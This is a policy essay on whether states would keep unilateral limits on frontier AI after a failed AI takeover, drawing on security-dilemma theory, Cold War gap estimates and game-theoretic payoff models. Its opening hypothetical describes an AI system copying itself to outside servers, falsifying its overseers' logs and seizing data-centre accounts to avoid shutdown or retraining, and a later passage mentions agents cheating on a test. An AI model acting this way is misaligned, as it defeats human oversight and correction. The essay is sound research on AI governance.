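# Would states keep limits on AI after a failed AI takeover if their rivals might not?

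## The question and the argument behind it

A limit on AI is a state's binding restriction on training, running, releasing or researching advanced AI systems. Chatham House (2026), a policy institute in London, argues that the present political economy of AI makes international coordination close to impossible, and that governments should prepare to use a crisis to achieve it. Critics of a pause doubt that restraint would hold. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument that if the United States stops and China does not, the United States falls behind, so each state does better by carrying on. Together, these positions raise the question of what happens if a crisis produces limits in only one country.

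Suppose a company runs an AI system that does much of its research. Over several weeks, the system copies itself to rented servers outside the company, falsifies the logs that its overseers read, and begins taking over the accounts that control the company's data centres, so that nobody can switch it off or retrain it. An engineer notices unusual network traffic. The company cuts the power, the cloud providers wipe the rented servers, and within a month the government bans every company in the country from running that system or training larger ones. A rival state, whose best systems are about six months behind, was not harmed and has announced no limits of its own.

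The gap is realistic. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes the American lead over China to be around seven months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar scenario in which an AI system escapes and copies itself to rentable servers, governments treat the escape as a "warning shot", and several countries agree to restrict new training runs. In the case above, though, only one country has acted. No takeover attempt of this kind has happened, so all evidence about what the government would do next comes from analogies and models.

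### What counts as a failed takeover attempt

In a failed takeover attempt, an AI system tries to gain lasting control over people or institutions against their will, and somebody stops it before it succeeds. Researchers more often write about "loss of control", a broader term. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In the passive form, people hand decisions to AI systems until nobody can practically oversee them. In the active form, a system works around human oversight or opposes it. A takeover attempt is active, and no human intends it.

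An AI takeover attempt differs from misuse because no human intended it. If a criminal group directs a model to attack a power grid, the police can go after the group, and the model may be no more dangerous for others to use than it was before. After a takeover attempt, the fault lies in the system, and perhaps in every system built the same way. The distinction is less clear when people deliberately give an AI hostile goals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that some people will try to do this, as the makers of ChaosGPT did soon after OpenAI launched GPT-4.

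AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In most incidents involving them, an agent breaks a rule because doing so helps it finish the job, and it makes no attempt to gain lasting control. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was severe but fits this pattern, because OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it mainly to agents cheating on a test.

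Attempts also differ in how far they get. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to interrupt. "Deviation" covers minor harm that people contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain, perhaps with great difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the example. A failed attempt falls into one of the first two categories. The scale leaves out what the system was trying to do, however. An attempt that an engineer catches on the second day might do less damage than a botched software update and still frighten a government far more. Investigators would also have to infer the system's aim from its records, which the system had falsified in the case above, so officials could spend months disputing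 what they had seen.

### Compute, weights and diffusion

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Building them takes compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) divides a laboratory's compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. All three use the same chips, so a government can halt the research that makes models more capable and let the other two continue.

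Training is the long computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Running the model means using those weights to answer requests or carry out tasks. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but a single cluster of only a few chips can run it. The weights of the leading open models, which anyone may download, take up about one terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive, and whoever has a copy can run the model. A government that wants to prevent training therefore has to watch a small number of very large sites, but preventing use could mean watching almost any room with a few chips in it.

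In Gan's model, a follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leading developer by publication, copying, hiring or theft. Diffusion contributes less as the gap closes, because the follower has less left to learn. This affects catch-up time, which is how long a leading state could halt before a rival that continues draws level. Gan's illustrative catch-up time for a follower six months behind is 12 months.

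### Kinds of limit, and how easily each comes off

A ban on using or releasing a model leaves its weights on a disk. Locking the weights up, as OpenAI did with the model behind the July break-in, puts them in guarded storage that only a few people can access. Lifting either limit takes an order and very little work.

A cap on training compute forbids training runs above a set size. Lifting it takes longer to have an effect, since a new model takes time to train, but the delay shrinks the longer the cap has been in force, because companies can go on building data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months even during a pause. Finke points out that even while the cap is in force, better data and algorithms keep improving models that stay under it. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls between threefold and sixtyfold each year.

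Restrictions on research are meant to solve that problem, and Barnett thinks a state would need some of them to hold AI back for more than a few months. They would probably take longer to reverse than a cap, because research teams would have scattered and someone would still have to do the research that was missed.

Deleting the weights is the hardest measure to undo, but the people who trained the model still know how they did it. Ordinary training also leaves copies on many machines. Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem, so a state could destroy every copy and still be unable to prove it.

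A government that lifts a limit on AI by mistake may not be able to reimpose it. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can recall weights that strangers have downloaded.

### Restraint alone, on terms, or together

Under unilateral restraint, a state keeps its limits whatever its rivals do. Under conditional restraint, it keeps them only while a rival meets stated terms, such as training no model above a certain size. Under reciprocal restraint, both sides agree to limit themselves, usually on condition that the other does the same. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes a similar division in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), with a step his company takes alone, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments.

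The government in the hypothetical case acted alone because it feared its own laboratories, but its restraint is not necessarily unilateral in the sense just given. It may never have decided what to do if its rival presses on, and its ministers may not know what they would do until they hear of a foreign breakthrough.

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Defection means advancing, openly or secretly, while the other side restrains itself. Verification is how one state checks that another is keeping its limits. The response window is the time a state has to answer a rival's secret advance before that advance becomes decisive. According to Gan, a country that restrains itself alone is left exposed, both countries can benefit if both restrain themselves, and an agreement holds only while each still has time to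 answer a secret advance.

### What "reopening" means

Reopening means that a restricted capability is used or developed again, through repeal, exemption, waiver or secret work. It can mean a first exemption, such as letting a cyber-defence agency run the locked-up model against intruders. It can mean renewed military work, with a defence ministry resuming training or research, quite possibly in secret. Or it can mean general release, when companies may again train and sell such systems. These events could be years apart, and a forecast that is right about the exemption may be badly wrong about general release, since an army can use a model that is never released to the public.

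Reopening a limit supports the argument that follows only if it happens before the danger has passed and because of what the rival is doing or might be doing. A government that raises its training cap because its scientists have learned to control such systems has not given way to a rival. Finke makes the same distinction for agreements, separating those that end because they have achieved their purpose from those that a party leaves while the purpose remains unmet.

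### The argument in five premises

Barnett gives the short version: a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, so sustained restraint of almost any kind implies international verification. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The restricted capability has large security value.
2. A rival that continues can overtake the state that stopped.
3. The state that stopped cannot tell whether the rival has stopped.
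4. Fear of the rival comes to outweigh the fear left by the incident.
5. Governments have the means to lift limits quickly.

Conclusion: unilateral limits will not last.

The first four premises describe a government's motive for lifting its limits, and the fifth describes its opportunity. Roussel and colleagues observe that states act on the dangers they perceive, so a government that wrongly thought its rival was about to overtake it would still lift its limits. The conclusion does not specify how long limits must stay in place to "last", and it does not cover limits that a rival has verifiably matched.

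The premise that restricted AI has security value looks like the easiest to grant. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that the abilities that justify restriction, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, are also the ones defenders will need. The premise would be false if older, permitted models did that work nearly as well, if engineers could remove the dangerous ability and keep the useful one, or if nobody dared to use the system. A defence ministry might hesitate to protect its networks with a model that has just tried to seize its maker's data centres.

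A rival may be unable to overtake the leader. If it has relied mainly on the leader's discoveries, its progress will slow once they stop coming. It may also lack chips or suffer a takeover attempt of its own. Even if it could overtake, this would hardly matter unless being ahead gave it something the former leader could not win back after restarting development.

On the third premise, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that, unlike nuclear weapons, AI is very hard to monitor because it is developed inside commercial clouds, and that mistrust between rivals blocks credible checks. The premise would be false if inspectors, satellites or electricity records could reliably reveal large training runs, and Barnett notes that most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres. If a rival continues openly, the argument doesn't need this premise. It matters only when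 the rival claims to have stopped or, as in the case above, has announced nothing.

The fourth premise is that a government's fear of its rival will eventually outweigh its fear of losing control of AI, as memories of the incident fade or the rival's progress becomes harder to ignore. When public figures called in October 2025 for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues, who quote this reply, built a model in which pausing serves a state's own interest if the harm it expects from losing control is large enough relative to what it expects to gain from supremacy. A failed takeover attempt would presumably raise its estimate of that harm. The premise is therefore false if the government goes on believing that its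 own next system is more dangerous than the rival's. It is also false if the incident frightens the rival into stopping too, and the government can see that it has stopped.

As for the means, *Sovereign by necessity?* says that an unexplained administrative letter imposed the American restrictions of June 2026, and officials can usually withdraw such restrictions with another letter. The premise would be false of a limit that only a legislature could repeal, or one that engineers had made physical by deleting weights or dismantling chips. A treaty could slow a government down by requiring notice before withdrawal. Finke recommends four months' notice for an agreement on AI, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build.

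## The security dilemma applied to AI limits

The argument that rivalry will undo a state's limits on AI rests on the security dilemma, a theory that political scientists worked out for armies, navies and nuclear weapons. Herz (1950) named the dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* and traced it to the lack of any authority above neighboring groups. No group feels entirely safe, so each keeps gathering power, and the competition can continue even if none wants to conquer anybody.

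In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asks why states cooperate as often as they do. In his account, much depends on what a state would lose if it held back and its rival did not. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but one that could not has to respond to the first ambiguous sign of danger. Jervis illustrates this with the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had a wide enough margin of safety that even a Soviet lead would not endanger it. Advocates replied: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." A government deciding whether to keep its AI limits would face much the same dispute.

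### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis then argues that one state's gain in security is more likely to come at another's expense when attack has the advantage over defence. By this he means that destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than protecting one's own. If a dollar spent on defence cannot offset a dollar spent on attack, both sides will tend to buy offensive weapons, and an arms race follows. If striking first gives an advantage, a crisis can turn into a war because neither side dares to wait.

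It also matters whether anyone can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Jervis's example is the submarine-launched missile of the 1970s, which was probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and was no use for hunting other submarines. Each superpower could build as many as it liked without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. Putting the two variables together gives four possible worlds:

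| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive means look alike** | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely and striking first pays | The dilemma persists, but rivals may all be reasonably secure |
| **Offensive and defensive means look different** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed; preparations give warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thought Europe before 1914 resembled the most dangerous of these worlds, because its leaders believed attack had a large advantage. In fact, trenches and machine guns favoured defence so heavily that Europe would have been in the safest world if its leaders had understood this. A technology's place in the table therefore depends partly on what governments believe about it, and those beliefs can be badly wrong.

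### Where advanced AI belongs

The strongest case for classifying AI under the most dangerous world comes from cyber operations. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, including one that was 27 years old. A defender has to repair every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that remains. The paper also cites an espionage campaign, disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The group targeted about thirty organisations and broke into roughly four.

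Finding flaws helps defenders too. Anthropic gave a chosen group of them early access to Mythos Preview, and installing a repair shuts out every attacker who relied on that flaw. Dodge and Hochberg object that the early access merely delayed offensive use. The delay still helps if defenders work quickly, and whoever has the better model should usually find the flaws first. This is much more reassuring for a leading state that keeps its best model working on defence than for one that has locked the model away.

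Nuclear weapons also favour the defender. In a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon considers artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people. He argues that it would not let a state reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power or defend perfectly against one. Defenders can use decoys and keep their systems off networks, and an attacker cannot rehearse a disarming strike in the real world. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state that fell behind in AI might suffer badly from spying and sabotage, but nobody could safely invade it. Jervis's theory treats mutual deterrence of this kind much like a strong defence.

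There is less disagreement about whether outsiders can tell offensive AI from defensive AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, write that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, whereas nuclear technology is specialised and relies on infrastructure that others can observe. Dodge and Hochberg give the example of a single model that writes a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with nothing for an inspector to notice. Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and companies to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by running it on distinct hardware. Until they do, AI belongs in the top row of the table, where offence and defence look alike. Comparison with cyber operations suggests the left-hand column, while comparison with nuclear deterrence suggests the right.

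Some scholars doubt that it matters much whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, concludes that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If so, even proof that AI favours defenders would do little to keep limits in place.

### How a rival may read a halt

Herz and Jervis wrote mostly about states that arm themselves. A state that halts AI development does the opposite, so its rival might feel safer and hurry less, reversing the spiral. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that each country sees the other's accelerating investment as a sign of aggressive intent, so talk of a race helps to create one. A halt would remove some of the apparent evidence of that intent.

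Limits on the leader's AI development might also tempt its rival to spend more. A follower six months behind would have little hope of overtaking a leader that kept advancing, but a better chance if the leader slowed down.

A rival might suspect a trick if the leader stops and urges everyone else to stop too. A general halt would preserve the leader's advantage, and the leader would still have the weights and could restart quickly. Dodge and Hochberg show how readily analysts suspect such motives. They interpret China's 2025 proposals for global AI governance as a follower's attempt to slow the leader while speeding up itself, and they expect Beijing to cheat on any agreement. Chinese analysts could be equally suspicious of an American halt. Jervis describes a naval precedent from between the world wars, when the British prime minister Ramsay MacDonald told the Japanese that "Nobody wanted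 Japan to be insecure." Britain may well have meant it, but a navy large enough to protect British shipping was bound to threaten any country with trade or a coastline.

### Security seekers and greedy states

Whether a halt calms a rival or tempts it depends on what the rival wants. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, separates states that expand because they feel insecure from "greedy" states, which have motives for expansion beyond security. His later article *Fear Factor* (2024) notes that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, while a government facing an insecure state has to consider that its own precautions may be causing the trouble. Keeping a halt on AI is therefore a mistake if the rival is greedy, because it gives the rival an opening, but ending the halt is a mistake if the rival is insecure, because it confirms the rival's fears and leads it to speed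 up.

A state could not easily tell from a rival's conduct whether the rival was aggressive or afraid, since either kind of state might keep training larger models. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, analysed an arms race in which neither side knows the other's aims, and found that a build-up raises suspicion even among perfectly rational observers. A rival that kept training AI out of fear would therefore look more aggressive than it was.

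Suppose instead that the rival announces its own halt. It might have stopped in good faith, or it might be waiting for the other country's research teams to disband. Kydd points out that an aggressive state will happily copy a concession that has little military importance. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain why with a later version of Kydd's model, in which a hostile state cooperates while the stakes are low so that the other side will cooperate when they are high. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, concludes that states can safely reveal their motives only where offensive and defensive means differ and neither has the advantage. AI does not meet the first condition.

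The rival also has trouble judging the intentions of the state that halted first. A greedy government has nearly as much reason as a peaceful one to switch off a system that has tried to seize its data centres. The rival could infer from the halt that the government feared its AI, but little about how it would use a system that obeyed.

Glaser thinks states should not respond to this uncertainty by assuming the worst, because a lack of information is no reason to think worse of a rival, and worst-case planning leads to needlessly provocative policies. But even good information has limits. Jervis notes that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a rival that is content today may have other aims in five years.

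### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Governments have also been badly wrong about how fast a rival was advancing. In July 1955 the Soviet Union flew the same ten heavy bombers over a reviewing stand six times, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012). American observers extrapolated Soviet production from the show, and pressure grew for the United States to build more bombers. *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a CIA history, records that the overestimate was later blamed on deception at this display. In 1957 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers by 1960. In 1958 it expected 100 to 200 by the same date, according to a White House aide's memo, *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*.

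A "missile gap" came next. In 1960 the CIA forecast that the Soviet Union would have 150 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961, according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The Army and Navy expected 50, and the Air Force 200. In September 1961, the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) used much firmer information and estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers. Even the lowest forecast was at least twice that estimate, and the Air Force's was at least eight times as high.

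Poor information was only part of the problem. British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence on the Soviet missile programme but came closer to the truth because they made different assumptions. A later CIA paper, *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), argues that the official estimates contributed to the crisis without causing it, and blames the impression left by Soviet successes in missiles and space flight from the summer of 1957. The agency was defending its own record, but the explanation is plausible, because people readily believe in hidden strength after a spectacular public success. One impressive model from a rival laboratory could have the same effect on a government that had stopped its own AI development.

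The people supplying the estimates may also have a stake in what they show. The Air Force gave the highest figures for Soviet missiles, and it would operate many of the American weapons built in response. AI companies would be in a similar position if a government asked them how quickly its rival was catching up. Arbel and Tokson quote a technology lobbyist and the head of a trade association who both cited the race with China as a reason to block state regulation of AI.

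The analogy is limited because the United States was already arming in the 1950s. The two gaps show that false fears can add to the pressure for a build-up, but not that they would end an existing limit. Better evidence also helped restraint. In July 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases, and the pictures showed none of the new Bison bombers. This evidence allowed the White House to refuse the Air Force's requests for more B-52s.

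### Would an AI lead be decisive?

Fear of a rival's progress makes most sense if being behind is disastrous. Arbel and Tokson argue that the competition has no end point, because countries keep adding to their military AI abilities and the knowledge behind those abilities leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about its methods, yet the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. A country could turn a temporary lead into a lasting victory only by permanently disabling its competitor, which would mean a war of domination. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-making equipment have lasted for decades, but attribute this to factories and manufacturing know-how that are hard to copy.

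Amodei wrote that Chinese projects with a lead would be able "to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) calls this "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks what the leader would be ahead in. A better model is not enough to produce drones, because somebody still has to obtain the minerals, build the factories and train the units. Bauschard's criticism seems right, since Amodei's sentence and his drone example don't explain how large the lead would have to be or how long it would have to last.

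The better argument for a decisive lead is that AI systems may improve themselves. If each generation does the research for the next, an advantage of a few months could grow into one that no follower can close. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because returns usually diminish and because progress will run into shortages of hardware and electricity, but they accept that the strategic advantages of superintelligence could be enormous. The dispute is therefore about whether self-improvement would widen a gap faster than diffusion closed it. If diffusion is faster, a state that stopped and fell behind could catch up by copying, and would lose less by stopping than the race argument implies.

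Restricted AI could have large security value without giving a state a decisive lead. The evidence from cyber operations is enough to support this, and Bauschard himself agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. The much stronger claim that a state which loses the lead loses everything remains unproven. Governments may act on that claim anyway, as Karl Mueller warns in the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

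The premise that states will come to fear their rivals more than another takeover attempt is weaker. Security-dilemma theory assumes that states control their weapons, and a government that has just survived a takeover attempt has reason to doubt that this holds for AI. Bauschard accuses Amodei of overlooking this problem, because Amodei warns that AI could escape human control but then treats China's AI as a tool under the Chinese state's control.

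Some officials already fear falling behind a rival more than they fear misaligned AI. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, whom Arbel and Tokson quote, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between an AI system's goals and those of the people it serves. He said this before any AI system had tried to seize control, and an attempt might change his mind or his successor's. A nuclear-armed state with a lead of several months would also have some of the margin that Jervis thought allows a government to wait. Its fear of the rival would probably grow as that lead shrank.

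## When stopping alone is in a state's interest

A government that has just survived a takeover attempt has to compare the danger from its rival with the danger from its own next AI system. It can do this with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two states each decide whether to stop developing frontier AI or to advance, and neither can bind the other. Each state's best choice depends on how it ranks four outcomes: both stop, both advance, it advances alone, or it stops alone.

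### Three games

In a prisoner's dilemma, both states would prefer both stopping to both advancing, but each does better by advancing whatever its rival does, because advancing keeps it from falling behind if the rival advances and lets it win if the rival stops. Even proof that the rival had stopped would not give a state reason to keep its limits in this game, since it could then win by advancing.

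In a stag hunt, also called an assurance game or a trust dilemma, each side does best by doing whatever the other does. The name comes from a story in which two hunters can bring down a stag together, while either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare goes hungry. The two stable outcomes are that both states stop or that both advance. A government in this position would keep its limits as long as it believed its rival was stopping too.

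Leaders of AI companies have begun to talk as if they were in a stag hunt. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), they see a choice between falling behind and losing control, and they want governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands how serious the stakes are.

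The third game is the only one of the three in which a state serves its own interests by stopping while its rival carries on. Stopping is best whatever the rival does, so news of a foreign breakthrough gives a government no reason to lift its limits.

### How the believed risk decides the game

Gan gives a set of payoffs that shows how a state can move from one game to another. Survival is worth 1 to each state, and strategic control, the power that comes with leading in AI, is worth 4. A state that advances alone gets all the control. If both advance or both stop, they share it equally, so each gets 2. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value to both states is 10 per cent if neither advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by what the state would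 then have, minus its costs:

| Outcome for a state | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances alone | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both stop | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It stops alone | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival stops, a state gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by stopping. If its rival advances, the state gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by stopping.

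Now suppose a failed takeover attempt convinces both governments that the technology is more dangerous than they had thought, and that one state advancing is as dangerous as two. Gan does not work through this case, but the same formulas cover it. The 10 per cent risk when both stop stays as it was:

| Risk if anyone advances | Advance alone | Both stop | Both advance | Stop alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
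| 20% | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Stag hunt |
| 80% | 0.2 | 2.5 | −0.2 | 0.0 | Stopping is always best |

Advancing alone becomes worth less than a joint halt at 34 per cent, and stopping alone becomes worth more than joining the race at 70 per cent. These thresholds depend on the values of 1 and 4, which Gan writes are not guided by any evidence. Halving the value of control from 4 to 2 lowers the thresholds to 20 and 40 per cent. A government that doubted whether an AI lead could be decisive would therefore have reason to stop alone at a much lower risk of catastrophe.

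### Why "they will build it anyway" matters

The threshold is as high as 70 per cent because, in that version, stopping alone does not make the world any safer: the rival's programme is enough to create the full danger. A state that stops saves 0.6 in costs but gives up its half of the control, which is worth 2 if the world survives. Stopping is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of survival is below 30 per cent. If stopping saved nothing, no risk short of certain catastrophe would justify stopping alone.

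The threshold falls if a state's own halt reduces the danger. If the risk from one racer stays at 20 per cent while the risk from two rises, stopping becomes the better answer to an advancing rival once the two-racer risk passes about 53 per cent, because dropping out cuts the danger back to 20 per cent. If the rival's programme alone carried a 40 per cent risk, the threshold would be 60 per cent. A government that thinks its rival is more likely to cause a catastrophe on its own therefore has to see a higher risk from both racing before it stops.

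In the 53 per cent case, however, the state would keep its limit while its rival advanced but drop it if it saw the rival stop. Advancing alone is still worth 3.2 to the state, while a joint halt is still worth 2.5. Game theorists call this game chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

The development of the atomic bomb during the Second World War shows how much a state's beliefs about its rival can matter. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, recount that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the American government to delay. Colleagues showed that this was improbable, but some worry remained until the first test. The government pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany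 had got. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

A state's own safety research can also weaken its reason for stopping. In the takeoff scenario behind Gan's model, a race from the start carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, so the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a rival's secret advance. After 6.1 months of safety research during a joint pause, the risk has fallen enough that the leader would rather restart. A government that stopped because it feared its own systems might therefore have reason to worry about its rival again as it learns to control those systems.

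### What happens when states choose how much risk to run

States in Gan's model either advance or stop, whereas players in earlier models choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its chance of avoiding disaster equals its safety level. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, a team's own success is worth 1, and a rival's success is worth less the more hostile the teams are.

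Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. In one example, two completely hostile teams compete, and capability can vary by up to twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution. By the paper's formulas, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. It is 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to skip precautions, but a leader that knows it is far ahead can take every precaution and still win. This favours restraint by a state with a comfortable lead.

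Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, while Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck affect the result. In the latter's model of a race between two states, decisiveness measures how reliably a small lead in performance brings victory. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a little corner-cutting on safety is more likely to win them. Unless decisiveness is high, the race is safer when the states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. This is because states that find they are far apart in capability compete less, which outweighs the extra danger when they find they are close.

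Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the dangerous case with Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. He did after the launch, and the United States had a satellite in orbit four months later. South Africa's secret nuclear weapons programme did not set off a comparable race, because the country's rivals did not know how advanced it was. A failed takeover attempt would resemble Sputnik in one respect, since the investigation would probably reveal to the world how capable the leading system was.

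Neither of these models includes a state that leaves the race. In both, a state's hostility determines how bad it considers a rival's victory compared with a catastrophe. A mildly hostile state considers the catastrophe much worse, so it takes more care. A completely hostile state considers them equally bad, so if it expects to lose, it gains nothing by being careful. The physicist Arthur Compton was far from that extreme. Discussing the risk that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

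### When catastrophe is worse than losing

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing to build superintelligence actually gives states reasons not to race. They accept its two main assumptions, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that states are well-informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. But a technology able to overwhelm the world's armies, they say, would be just as dangerous to its maker if it escaped control. They add that a rival that expected a state to succeed might attack its data centres first, and that even an obedient system would give the few people who controlled it enough power to end democracy at home.

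Katzke and Futerman conclude that the AI race is a stag hunt. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both stop and 1 if both advance. If only one stops, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. These payoffs support an agreement to stop but not stopping alone, because a state whose rival advances does better by advancing too.

They also give an example in which a state builds superintelligence despite the danger. The United States believes that if it builds one, there is a 10 per cent chance it will lose control of the system. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. It regards those outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. If a failed takeover attempt raised its estimate of the chance of losing control to 30 per cent, it would hold back. But if it thought China was 90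 per cent likely to build superintelligence, it would still build after the same incident.

Roussel and colleagues go further by letting a catastrophe be many times worse than losing. In their model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each either races, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. They measure the cost of losing control against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. Depending on that cost, the size of the lead, the winner's advantage and the uncertainty about who will win, the states find themselves in one of four "worlds":

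- In Safe Harmony, both pause.
- In Trust, both prefer a joint pause to a race, but each will pause only if it expects the other to do so. This is the stag hunt.
- In Preemption, both race. The prisoner's dilemma belongs here.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

The outcome called Subversion most closely matches the case of a country that restricts its AI after a failed takeover attempt while a rival six months behind carries on. The paper's formulas show how much a lead helps produce this outcome. In a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty, a state that is level with a racing rival will pause only if it thinks losing control would be at least about nine times as bad as winning would be good. For a frontrunner that would win an even contest 88 per cent of the time, the threshold falls to about 1.4 times. The laggard would join the pause only at about 3.6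 times. Between those two values, the frontrunner pauses, the laggard races, and neither has a reason to change course.

This result is encouraging for unilateral restraint, but the model makes pausing look less harmful to a state's chances than a real halt would be, because a state that pauses in the model is still in the race. In the example above, the frontrunner keeps a 62 per cent chance of winning while its rival races. A government that had banned training outright would lose that chance if the ban lasted long enough for the rival to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues also treat the competition as a single decision, and they note that pausing may stop being rational once further safety work brings less benefit than getting ahead of the opponent.

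Their model is also poorly suited to studying an incident. In it, racing is riskier than pausing because the racer gives up safety for speed, so raising the risk of racing also makes racing faster. If the risk is 30 per cent, two evenly matched states must consider losing control about 21 times as bad as winning is good before either will pause alone. After a failed takeover attempt, states would instead learn that the technology is more dangerous at the same speed. Gan's payoffs are better suited to studying that change.

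### How far a failed takeover attempt would move the estimate

Expert estimates of the risk of disaster are well below the thresholds from Gan's payoffs. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster such as the permanent loss of human control, and they choose 15 per cent as a reasonable figure. A government that started there would have to more than double its estimate to face a stag hunt, and multiply it by nearly five before it would stop alone if its rival was going to build the technology anyway.

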